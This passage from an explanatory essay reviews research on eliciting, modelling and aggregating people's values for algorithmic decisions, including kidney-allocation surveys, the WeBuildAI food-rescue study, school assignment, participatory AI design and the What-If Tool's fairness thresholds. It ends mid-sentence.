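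Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these changes were legitimate. Someone who uses fewer features by the fourth session may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired of reading about kidney patients. A system should follow the change if it reflects learning and probably ignore it if it reflects fatigue, but the choices look the same in both cases. Software can give recent answers more weight, which suits someone who has learned something, or it can assume that some answers are mistakes, which suits someone whose attention lapses. Using either method on the wrong person makes the model worse.

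Both kidney studies asked members of the public about fictional patients, and many participants dropped out. Doctors or patients might answer more consistently, or their preferences might be unstable for other reasons.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Even a perfectly consistent person may not decide the way the utility formula assumes. The twenty people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* had to explain their choices aloud, including those on two pairs from the Boerstler study. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before counting it.

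One participant cared whether a patient had dependants but not whether there was one or two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. A weighted sum can't represent this, because each dependant adds the same amount to a patient's score. Some people counted time on the waiting list only when it approached the five to ten years that patients on dialysis typically live. Others weighted a feature differently depending on the rest of the case, such as counting dependants only when the patient was young and the children probably were too. One person gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were closer on everything else.

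Extra features can accommodate these habits, but some reasonable-sounding rules don't fit any formula that gives each patient a score. One participant looked at years of life first, and turned to the number of dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and compare three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 14 | 1 |
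| R | 18 | 0 |

P and Q are close on years, so the rule chooses P based on dependants. It chooses Q over R for the same reason. But P and R are eight years apart, so it chooses R based on years. The rule therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because P's score would have to be higher than itself. A model that takes both patients as input could reproduce the rule, but it would also reproduce the cycle. The participant might well want to change the rule after seeing this.

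Some participants didn't have a settled view to model. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. During the interview, four changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered. One of them said a patient's expected working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Two changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons, so the interview seems to have helped form the opinions it was recording.

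Some evidence still supports linear formulas. When offered five descriptions of how they might have decided, many participants said that weighting features and adding them up fitted best, although they could only say which features counted more and couldn't give numbers. People's explanations may also leave out what actually influenced them. A model can predict people's choices without reproducing their reasoning, and Boerstler and colleagues' models matched about 90% of each person's choices on average. But those models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent thresholds, so their accuracy doesn't show that a weighted sum is adequate.

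### Criteria that change as people see results

With language models, people usually have to judge open-ended text, which makes listing in advance everything that might matter even harder. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) with EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on a model's output. It suggests criteria, the developer edits them and marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool chooses the checks that best match those marks. Nine professionals tried it, mostly on a task in which a language model picked out the names of entities from 100 tweets.

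Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable if the model removed the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Several people went back to change earlier marks.

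Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. The paper concludes that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. The study had only nine participants, most of whom hadn't chosen the task, so it can't show how common the problem is, though it seems plausible for any job with varied outputs. It is also unclear whether the new criteria were better. The two people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do, as some Wekinator students did with their instruments.

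The closest later test, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), found more mixed results. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in their own field, then another seven after a gap that was typically about three weeks. One idea appeared in both sets. Ratings of its overall quality were only moderately reliable, scoring 0.59 on a correlation-like measure of agreement where 1 would mean identical ratings. An individual's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before anyone could be confident that the change was real. But the relative importance that participants gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed stable, which suggests that they applied the same priorities unevenly.

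This doesn't contradict the EvalGen result, because the researchers supplied all eight criteria and participants couldn't add any. The same study tuned an automatic judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The chosen ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared when the team corrected for changes in people's standards. That correction relies on each person's two ratings of a single idea, and the average rise of 0.44 points could have been chance. Subtracting such a noisy number can hide a real improvement, so this is fairly weak evidence that people's standards had changed.

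Practice alone may not improve people's judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over the first two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to treat having more references as a sign of credibility, without consistently checking how good the references were.

### Ways to handle unstable answers

The simplest remedy is to repeat questions and take the majority answer. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and their lapses are independent, the majority of three attempts will match it about 95% of the time. If they give it only 60% of the time, three attempts raise the figure only to 65%, so repetition helps least where people are most uncertain. It also makes matters worse if the person has changed their mind, because old answers can outnumber new ones. The kidney studies tested repetition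 as a way to detect instability, and it worked for that purpose. But repeated sessions are demanding for participants. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks in the 2025 study, only 132 completed all five sessions.

A system could also let people answer "undecided". Both kidney surveys forced a choice, so they can't show how many reversals this would prevent. Boerstler and colleagues recommend modelling indecision, and cite earlier work on it by McElfresh and colleagues, but didn't try it themselves. The option would be useful for near-ties, since the software could infer that the two scores are close. It would be ambiguous when people want more information, as some interviewees did, because they might have a strong preference once they knew whether a patient's children were young. Even when a decision-maker is indifferent, someone still has to receive the kidney, and the choice matters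 to both patients.

Another option is to show people their contradictory answers and ask them to resolve the contradictions. Keswani and colleagues suggest this for people who weigh many features and answer inconsistently, but they did not test it. An experiment could show half the participants their conflicting answers, then check a week later whether that half had become more consistent than the rest. It would also need to record participants' reasons, because people may become consistent just by remembering their earlier answers.

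*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) tests people's stated preferences against difficult cases. Members of an online community use it to write instructions for a shared chatbot, and it generates example conversations that may expose a gap between what the instructions produce and what people want, or a disagreement among the members. In a validation study, participants found these conversations more useful than standard test cases for exposing both kinds of problem. This is evidence that well-chosen cases make people reconsider, but the study did not measure whether their revised judgements were more stable.

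### Reflective equilibrium

Kuo and colleagues liken this way of working to reflective equilibrium, a method proposed by the political philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise either, and they continue until the principles and judgements fit together. The person should use considered judgements, not ones made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest.

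Suppose someone believes that only medical facts should decide who gets a kidney, but feels sure that, of two medically identical patients, the one who is the only parent of a small child should have it. They could give up this judgement, on the grounds that a childless person's life matters just as much. Or they could amend the principle so that dependants may break a tie between medically equal patients. But if the parent would gain nine years of life and the other patient ten, and the person still favours the parent, they are treating dependants as more than a tie-breaker, and have to revise the principle or the judgement again. A staff member at 412 Food Rescue whose rules and choices diverged faced the same sort of conflict.

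In the wide version of the method, people must also make their principles and judgements fit their background theories, such as accounts of what fairness is or how people behave. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that these theories should rest on evidence largely independent of the judgements they help to assess. Otherwise a person might just be making their prejudices more consistent. The result is always provisional, since new experiences or information can lead the person to revise any part of it.

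Asking people to resolve their own conflicting answers appeals to designers partly because it doesn't require people to start with complete and fixed preferences. It also gives people a chance to explain why they chose one answer over the other. If they can, there is good reason to treat the change as learning rather than noise, whereas a sequence of choices alone can't provide that explanation.

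Fitting a model to someone's choices can look like reflective equilibrium, because the software also makes repeated adjustments until things fit. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against equating the two, because optimisation pursues an objective that somebody has already specified. In the pairwise method, the software changes the weights but not the recorded choices, the features or the formula. A person seeking reflective equilibrium could withdraw a choice or realise that an important feature is missing.

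The method can lead a person to a coherent set of views that is still wrong. The cases they see first may also influence which principles they settle on, so if a tool picks those cases, its designers may influence the result. Researchers could measure the effect of order by giving two groups the same cases in different orders and comparing their final principles.

Two people can each have carefully worked out, stable and coherent views and still disagree about which patient should get a kidney. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes proposals to guide language models by seeking agreement on particular cases, which may be possible even among people who can't agree on principles, though not always.

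## Can a group build one policy from its members' values?

412 Food Rescue has to tell drivers where to take donated food, even when its donors, volunteers and pantries disagree about what is fair. Lee and colleagues developed a procedure called WeBuildAI for making one decision from these conflicting views, and spent a year trying it with people involved in the service. Each person built a model of their own views, so the group didn't have to agree on a formula. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and its ranking counts as the vote of the person who built it.

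### One model per person

The 23 participants were the three employees who handled matching, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. None had a background in programming. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The others dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed, which left only two donors.

In the first session, participants answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons while thinking aloud. Each comparison showed two randomly generated recipients, described by travel time, number of clients, weeks since the last donation, the local poverty rate and a few other factors. Software then used each person's answers to fit a weight for every factor, much as in the earlier pairwise examples.

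In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to different levels of each factor. They tried the rules on three to five new pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen people then chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

Before the third session, every participant answered the same 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed each person both of their models as graphs of the points each level of a factor earned, without saying which model was which. Together they reviewed every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person's answers. Ten of the fifteen participants chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose their own rules.

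The table shows how often each model matched the person's answers to the 50 new comparisons. One staff member chose the learned model but didn't complete the questions.

| Participant | Learned model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|
| School dining manager (D2) | 86% | 68% |
| Grocery store manager (D4) | 78% | 68% |
| Staff member (F2) | 92% | 68% |
| Staff member (F3) | 92% | 86% |
| Human services manager (R1) | 90% | 80% |
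| Shelter and pantry director (R2) | 90% | 76% |
| Pantry employee (R3) | 78% | 70% |
| Pantry employee (R5) | 94% | 92% |
| Meal delivery manager (R7) | 74% | 74% |
| Volunteer (V1) | 90% | 76% |
| Volunteer (V3) | 92% | 82% |
| Volunteers (V4, a couple) | 78% | 82% |
| Volunteer (V5) | 56% | 80% |
| Volunteer (V6) | 68% | 88% |

On average, the learned models matched 83% of answers and the handwritten rules 78%. With only 50 questions per person, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Many participants had also retrained the learned model after writing their rules, so it reflected their more recent thinking. The test also used the same kind of question the learned models had trained on, which assumes that people's choices about cases are the best record of their values, and not everyone accepted that.

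The learned models also could not represent a preference for medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which several participants held. A single weight on size can only favour bigger organisations, favour smaller ones or ignore size. Lee and colleagues tried a curved formula, which captured these preferences better but was slightly less accurate overall, most likely because each person had answered too few questions to fit the extra weights. They kept the straight-line version, which was also the easiest to explain. That was reasonable, but it meant that the votes of people who preferred medium-sized organisations and chose the learned model were based on a slightly distorted version of their views. Four of the five people who chose their own rules did so because those rules better weighed what mattered to them and left out what didn't.

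### What the two models brought out

The fifth was R2, who directed a shelter and food pantry. His learned model matched 45 of his 50 answers and his own rules matched 38, but he chose the rules. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he trusted neither his answers to the comparisons nor a model built from them. On his view, the twelve answers that differed from his rules were mistakes, so the accuracy figures don't show which model represents him better.

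Staff member F3, by contrast, chose the learned model over her own rules because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. Her rules gave most weight to factors such as income and poverty, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about her daily work and paid more attention to travel time. She still liked writing rules as a way of pushing herself beyond operational thinking.

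It is hard to say which model contains F3's real values. Her choices may reflect practical knowledge that her rules left out, such as how difficult it is to find a driver for a long trip. They may also reflect the habits of a busy dispatcher, which she would drop if she had more time. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encourages abstract and idealistic thinking, while comparisons bring to mind real organisations and the emotions and constraints associated with them. A designer who used only comparisons would have recorded F3's concern with travel time but might never have learned about her more egalitarian rules.

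Alternating between the two methods also helped people notice their inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter, and then used new comparisons to test that principle. This resembles the back-and-forth of reflective equilibrium, which the researchers had in mind when they designed the procedure.

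People discovered other assumptions when they saw each other's models. The service's employees had each been matching donations according to their own reading of its mission. They learned that some favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and that they weighted poverty, income and food access differently. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One volunteer's model did depend mainly on travel time, but another gave equal weight to travel time and recipients' needs. F2 wondered whether she had been hearing only from the volunteers who complained.

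Eight participants viewed the service more favourably afterwards, partly because they had seen how hard its decisions were. But V6, a volunteer in her twenties, trusted the service less after learning that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still considered the algorithm fair because a group had built it. Her reaction seems reasonable, and an organisation that invites people to inspect its values should expect some of them to dislike what they find.

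### How the models vote

When a donation arrives, each person's model scores all the available recipients and ranks them. The Borda rule then combines the rankings. With m options, each ranking gives m − 1 points to its first option, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points wins.

The earlier example, in which one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, comes from Lee and colleagues. The first voter gives a two points and b one, and the second gives b two points and c one. The totals are 2 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c, so b wins. The voters have different favourites, but one of them ranks a last, while neither ranks b below second.

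The result also depends on which other options are on the list. If c closes for the day, the first voter gives one point to a, the second gives one point to b, and the vote is a tie. So b won only because the list included c, which nobody ranked first. The food service had 380 eligible recipients, and any rule for choosing which to include in a vote could change the winner in the same way, even if it removes only recipients with no chance of winning.

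The team chose Borda because it is fairly simple and because theoretical work by some of its members suggested that it works well even when rankings are noisy estimates of what people want, as they are here because the voters are imperfect models. Participants liked that every recipient got a score, and several compared the method to democratic voting, although the researchers had deliberately not described it that way. But three people found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that they would prefer Borda to other voting rules.

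All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the service's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of the fifteen gave staff the largest share, because staff run the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, gave the smallest or joint smallest share to donors, whose involvement ends when the food leaves their premises.

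The algorithm divides each group's share equally among its members. With all 23 models voting, each staff member has about 15.3 votes out of 100, each recipient organisation 3, each volunteer 3.2 and each donor 1.8. These unequal weights can easily reverse a result. If the first voter in the example is a staff member and the second a recipient organisation, a gets 2 × 15.3 ≈ 31 points, b gets 15.3 + 2 × 3 ≈ 21, and c gets 3. Option a now wins, although the recipient organisation ranks it last.

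The voting shares also affect the balance between distance and need. Staff tended to weight travel time and the date of the last donation well above everything else. The other groups spread their weight fairly evenly over every factor except the size of the organisation. Giving staff a larger share of the vote would therefore probably shift the policy in the same direction as raising the weight on travel time in a formula, but the amount of extra travel time that a given difference in poverty justifies isn't written down anywhere.

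### What the algorithm would have done

To see what policy the votes produced, Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the service had handled over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
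| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm was much closer to an even distribution than the dispatchers were. Unlike random choice, the algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas.

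The algorithm improved on both need and distance, which is surprising because everyone involved had expected the two to conflict. The likely reason is that the dispatchers had not been weighing them carefully. They often chose recipients for convenience, or because they remembered sending food there recently, which left room to find recipients that were both nearer and poorer. Once a service has made these easy improvements, helping poorer areas further will probably mean longer drives, and the values in the models will matter more.

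The simulation may overstate how well the algorithm would work in practice. It excluded recipients that were closed or didn't accept the type of food, but a real dispatcher may also find that a pantry turns down the donation or that no volunteer wants the trip. The study also didn't compare the algorithm with one that the staff or researchers had designed on their own. A simple formula that favoured poor, nearby and recently overlooked recipients might have done just as well. The results therefore show that a group can build a workable policy together, but not that the group's involvement made the policy better.

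The algorithm was not yet in use when the paper came out in 2019. The team had connected it to the service's record-keeping software, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and the paper describes field deployment as the next step. The outputs moved in the direction participants favoured, but only on past data. This limits the support the study gives to *The Right to AI* (2025), which cites it as evidence that community participation can align an algorithm's outputs with local values.

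### One score for everyone, or many

WeBuildAI keeps each person's model separate until the vote. A simpler method is to pool everybody's comparisons and fit one set of scores to them, as chatbot developers usually do with a reward model. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) examines what is lost by pooling.

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several sets tie, something else has to decide which patients get a kidney. In earlier work, Freedman and others had used public opinion to break ties. They asked 289 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to compare eight fictional patients who differed in age, drinking habits and whether they had skin cancer in remission. From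 the pooled answers they estimated a score for each type of patient. They used a reward model's choice rule in a different form, where the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

A 30-year-old who drank heavily and had no cancer scored 0.103, and a 70-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer scored 0.070. By this rule, people would choose the younger patient 0.103 / 0.173 ≈ 60% of the time. But if the algorithm has one kidney for these two patients, it always picks the one with the higher score. The 40% of choices that favor the older patient have no effect, and the scores don't show whether people disagreed, as with the frank and tactful chatbot answers.

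Freedman proposed estimating how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Each time a new patient and donor join the exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. In some cases, the software therefore ranks patients by weights that only a minority of people hold.

She compared three versions of the algorithm in a simulated exchange, with 50 runs of five years each. All three matched about 62% of patients. To measure how well they satisfied people's preferences, she recorded where each recipient's type ranked under the randomly drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median result was 3.24 for the new version, 3.66 for the version using pooled scores and 4.06 for the version that ignored preferences.

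The new version was almost bound to win, because it is designed to satisfy the same random rankings that the measure uses. The result gives some idea of how much pooling loses, about 0.4 of a place out of eight, but it doesn't show that people would want a kidney exchange to work this way. Two patients with identical histories could fare differently because the software happened to draw weights that were harsh on drinkers. Some would call that a fair way to share power between moral views, and others arbitrary. Freedman also notes that the survey participants were not representative of society, and suggests looking for ways to let medical experts correct the outcomes.

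WeBuildAI preserves more of the disagreement than pooled scores do and lets a person act on it. For each of the twelve recipients it recommends, the software shows the dispatcher the total Borda score and the average ranking from each stakeholder group, so the dispatcher can see if volunteers rank a pantry high and staff rank it low. F3 said she might use this information to decide between two similar organisations. Averages still hide disagreements within a group, such as the one between volunteers who cared mainly about travel time and those who cared as much about need.

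### Who was missing

None of the recipient organisations' clients, who eat the donated food, built a model. Lee and colleagues left them out because most don't know how the donations reach them and because the service, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff at the organisations represented the clients' interests. Five clients had taken part in the 2017 interviews from which the researchers drew the list of factors, but no client had any say in the weights.

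These reasons are understandable, but the decision to leave clients out matters more than most of the decisions participants got to make. The four participating groups held all the votes, so clients had none. The clients' stand-ins were also an uncertain guide, since several recipient organisations had told the researchers in earlier interviews that they couldn't say whose need was greater. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to asking for volunteers in a sector that is mostly white in Pittsburgh. Volunteering for the service itself requires a car and free time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say they planned to recruit clients and members of minority groups in the next version.

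Such gaps are common. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects found their participants. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or label its data. Researchers usually contacted participants first, and often didn't document how. Some projects left people out because they were hard to reach or only indirectly connected to the system, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers.

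### When the menu is the problem

Including everyone affected is not enough if the form of the question prevents them from saying what they want. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) makes this argument about how San Francisco assigned children to public schools.

Under a system that began in 2011, families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. An algorithm then assigned places to satisfy these rankings as far as seats allowed. When a school had too many applicants, some children had priority, such as those with an older sibling there or from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. A lottery settled the remaining ties. The school district hoped the system would produce diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools. But families found it hard to navigate, segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted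 to redesign the system.

Families can use a ranking to show which of the available schools they prefer, but not to say that those schools are the wrong ones. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council, for example, wanted high-quality programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, with protected access for local children, so that families wouldn't have to leave their communities for a good education. Rankings also don't show why a family chose as it did. Some parents had no car or no time to travel with their child, and the lack of school bus routes limited which schools they could consider. If they ranked a nearby school first for that reason, the algorithm treated it as their favourite.

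Satisfying everyone's ranking can therefore preserve segregation. Suppose a city has two schools with 100 places each. The hundred families in the north rank the well-funded northern school first. The hundred families in the south have no bus to it, so they rank the southern school first. The algorithm gives every child their first choice, and the schools remain completely segregated. Robertson and Salehi report that San Francisco's real schools would also have stayed heavily segregated by race and income if every child had got their first choice. Giving priority to children from neighbourhoods with weak schools didn't solve the problem. Most of the eligible children got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

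Parents also relied heavily on other parents for information, so their rankings were not independent judgements of quality. White, well-off parents told the interviewers that people in their circles strongly preferred a few schools they regarded as the best, and these often had more white, well-off pupils. Many parents struggled to compile a list but then defended it firmly as the best reflection of their child's interests. Asking people to state a preference may make them more attached to it, which would make compromise harder.

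One important value assumption in this system was the order of the priority categories, which families couldn't influence through their rankings. In 2014 the district considered a proposal to put children who lived near a school ahead of children from underserved neighbourhoods. Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed officials simulations in which this change slowed progress towards equal access, a goal the district cared about, and the simulations influenced their decision to reject it. Only the officials could use the simulations in this way, and Robertson and Salehi want families to be able to direct such analyses too.

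Robertson and Salehi still accept that collecting and combining preferences can build trust when the people involved have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite Lee and colleagues on this point. They also suggest letting families weight features of schools, such as distance or language programmes, or give their views on the priority categories. These changes would bring school assignment closer to the food service's method, but the families would still need to discuss which features to include. Robertson and Salehi base their argument on one district and didn't test any of these alternatives.

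The food service also differs from the schools because parents were competing for places for their own children, whereas WeBuildAI treats someone's choice between two recipients as a judgement about which donation would do more good. People who are all trying to answer the same moral question may be easier to combine into one policy than people with opposing interests. But the objection about the menu still applies, because the models can only rank organisations that already work with the service. A poor neighbourhood with no pantry never appears as an option, however much weight the voters give to poverty. The phrase "fairly equal power" also fits the four groups that voted better than it fits the clients who didn't vote.

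### How much influence participants usually get

WeBuildAI gave its participants far more influence than most projects that describe themselves as participatory. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed twelve researchers and practitioners who had worked on them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing features, the objective or the decision thresholds, and only eight tried to involve them in deciding what the system was for. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases, and three projects involved community members throughout.

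Most participants therefore had no say in the parts of a system that usually contain value assumptions. They could comment on how a system explained its decisions but not on what it should aim for. None of the projects let participants decide against AI, but the reviewers had searched for AI projects, so they would have missed any that participants had stopped.

Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. That is a weakness if people's values change as they think about them. One interviewee, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, found that many people's priorities were very different by the end of the process, and compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target". Some people began by caring about resources near them, then started to wonder whether poverty and income should count as well.

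The same interviewee explained that a project might let models vote on people's behalf because nobody can vote a hundred times a day on where to send resources, and each decision may have to happen within a minute or two. Delgado and colleagues accept that these constraints are real but worry that a trained model will keep voting according to its owner's old views until someone updates it. Lee and colleagues considered an open system in which people could join or update their models at any time. That would help only if people noticed that their views had changed and came back to update their models.

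Most of the interviewees had wanted to give participants more power than they did, but company targets, short timelines, university semesters and the need to publish limited them. Several argued that a little participation, even two hours of somebody's time, was better than none. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token consultation can strengthen existing inequalities or replace something more meaningful. They recommend that a project state at the start which decisions participants will control. This seems sensible whichever side is right, since it would at least prevent a company from presenting a survey about minor design choices as community control.

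There is less evidence about government, where decisions can be more serious. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, say there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. The paper is a workshop proposal with no new data, but the workshop's organisers include Min Kyung Lee, who led the food service study, and others who work in this area, so their admission deserves some weight.

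Saxena and colleagues also point out that most public agencies can't build AI systems themselves and often buy them from private companies. By the time an agency consults residents, a vendor may already have chosen the features, the objective and the defaults. They suggest writing participation into the contract, for instance by requiring the vendor to hold design sessions with the community. Amsterdam has started to ask vendors to show how they will involve citizens throughout a project, but in 2025 the city was still working out how to judge whether vendors had met its requirements.

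## How can a person see what a policy will do before it is used?

People who have set a policy's weights, written its rules or voted on it may still not know what decisions it will produce. Lee and colleagues ran their algorithm for the food service on past donations to find out. People can also change a single case and see whether the decision changes. For a system that acts step by step, such as a robot, they can watch selected moments of its behaviour. None of these methods requires them to understand how the policy works internally.

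### Changing one case

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source program from Google that lets people edit single cases and view results for a whole population. The program needs only a trained model and a set of example cases. The main demonstration uses census records and two models that predict whether somebody earns at least $50,000 a year. The user picks a person, edits any feature and runs the model again. One person had a capital gain of $3,411, and a neural network gave them a score of 0.336 for high income. Raising the gain to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991. The same kind of edit can test a value assumption. For example, someone could change only a loan applicant's sex and see whether the applicant still gets the loan.

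The network had learned that a small capital gain pointed to a lower income than either a large gain or none at all, so a user who made only one edit might wrongly conclude that a larger gain always raises the score. The tool can reveal this pattern by plotting the score at ten evenly spaced values of a feature. Capital gains in the data ran up to $100,000, so those values would be about $11,000 apart, and a user would probably have to narrow the range to see what happens around $3,000.

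The tool can also search for the nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar case in the data that got the opposite decision. For a rejected loan applicant, this would be the most similar person who was successful. The tool measures similarity by adding up the differences on every feature:

- For a number, it divides the difference by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread.
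- For a category, it counts a match as 0 and a mismatch as the probability that two cases picked at random would match.

Suppose two applicants differ in age by six years, where the standard deviation is twelve, and in sex, where the data are split evenly. Each difference adds 0.5, so the distance between the applicants is 1. In the census example, the nearest high earner was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain.

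This rule contains a value assumption about which people count as similar. It also means that a mismatch adds very little to the distance when a category has many possible values. If a hundred police officers had each made the same number of stops, two random records would share an officer 1% of the time, so a different officer would add only 0.01.

Wexler and colleagues report that a group of MIT students trained a simple model on Boston police records to imitate officers' decisions about whether to frisk or search someone they had stopped. The students had not planned to look closely at the officer's identity, but when they ignored the date and time, the nearest counterfactual (the most similar record with a different prediction) often differed only in the officer. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race. The search found real cases where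 the prediction changed with the officer, but it is weaker evidence for that ranking. If the tool treated the officer as a category, the search would have favoured pairs with different officers over pairs that differed in race. The model also imitated what officers did after stopping someone, so it couldn't show whom they chose to stop.

The other two reported uses, both at a large technology company, exposed bugs. A researcher noticed that changing one feature never affected a model's predictions, and found that the feature wasn't reaching the model. An engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement, and found that the code for one had swapped the first and last readings. The usual tests hadn't caught this because the same faulty code had prepared the test data. Tests can miss a hidden value assumption in the same way if the training and test data share it.

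The people who built the tool chose these three successes and reported no comparison with other methods. Wexler and colleagues had also hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use it, but most users had some experience of machine learning because the tool requires a trained model and a dataset. A pantry client would need someone else to set it up.

### Moving a threshold

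A policy can look reasonable in each case but produce totals that people object to. The What-If Tool lets users split the cases into groups, move the decision threshold for each group and compare the results. To illustrate the effect of these controls, we can imagine that a lender scores ten applicants in each of two groups from 0 to 100 and that we know who would repay.

| | Scores of people who would repay | Scores of people who would default |
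|---|---|---|
| Group A | 92, 88, 84, 79, 68, 62 | 74, 51, 43, 30 |
| Group B | 86, 73, 64, 47 | 58, 55, 41, 36, 28, 19 |

With a shared threshold of 60, the lender approves seven people in group A and three in group B. A shared threshold makes the approval rates equal only if it approves everyone or nobody. To make ten loans at equal approval rates, the lender needs a threshold of about 70 for group A and 50 for group B.

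| Setting | Thresholds (A, B) | Approved (A, B) | Loans repaid | Loans defaulted | Good payers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 60, 60 | 7, 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| One threshold, with a default five times as bad as refusing a good payer | 75, 75 | 4, 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal approval rates, ten loans | 70, 50 | 5, 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal approval rates among good payers | 60, 45 | 7, 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

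Someone who chooses a single threshold is taking the view that people with the same score should get the same decision. They are also assuming that a score means the same thing in both groups.

The second row changes the tool's "cost ratio", which is how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. The tool then finds the threshold with the lowest total cost. The default ratio is 1, which builds in the value assumption that refusing a good payer is exactly as bad as lending to someone who defaults. In this example, raising the ratio to 5 also cuts group B's approvals from three to one, although the user has only expressed a view about bad loans.

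Requiring equal approval rates, or demographic parity, reflects the view that each group should get the same share of credit. Under this policy, someone in group A with a score of 68 is refused while someone in group B with a score of 55 gets a loan. In this example, the first would have repaid and the second defaults. But real scores may be too low for a group, and then the same change could give loans to people who repay. When Wexler and colleagues applied this setting to their census models, it raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women.

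The last row is equal opportunity, as researchers usually define it. On this view, people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group, even if overall approval rates differ. A real lender would struggle to check this, because it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Wexler and colleagues define the term differently, as equal percentages of correct predictions among the people the model approves. Thresholds of 75 and 60 would satisfy their definition, because all four people approved in group A and all three in group B repay. Anyone who selects "equal opportunity" from a menu therefore needs to know which definition the software applies.

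The tool also offers equal accuracy, which the shared threshold of 60 already provides because nine of the ten decisions in each group are correct. But the mistake in group A is lending to someone who defaults, while the mistake in group B is refusing someone who would have repaid. Equal accuracy counts these mistakes as equivalent, though the person refused the loan would probably disagree.

Early versions of the tool rearranged a picture of all the cases whenever the user moved a threshold. Users found the constant movement confusing, so the team replaced the picture with tables of correct and incorrect decisions and a chart of error rates.

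### Watching an agent's most important moments

A loan decision is a single event, but a robot or a game-playing program takes thousands of small actions, and each affects what it faces next. Nobody has time to watch them all. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people a short video of the moments when the agent's choice makes the most difference. They measure the importance of a situation, or state, s as

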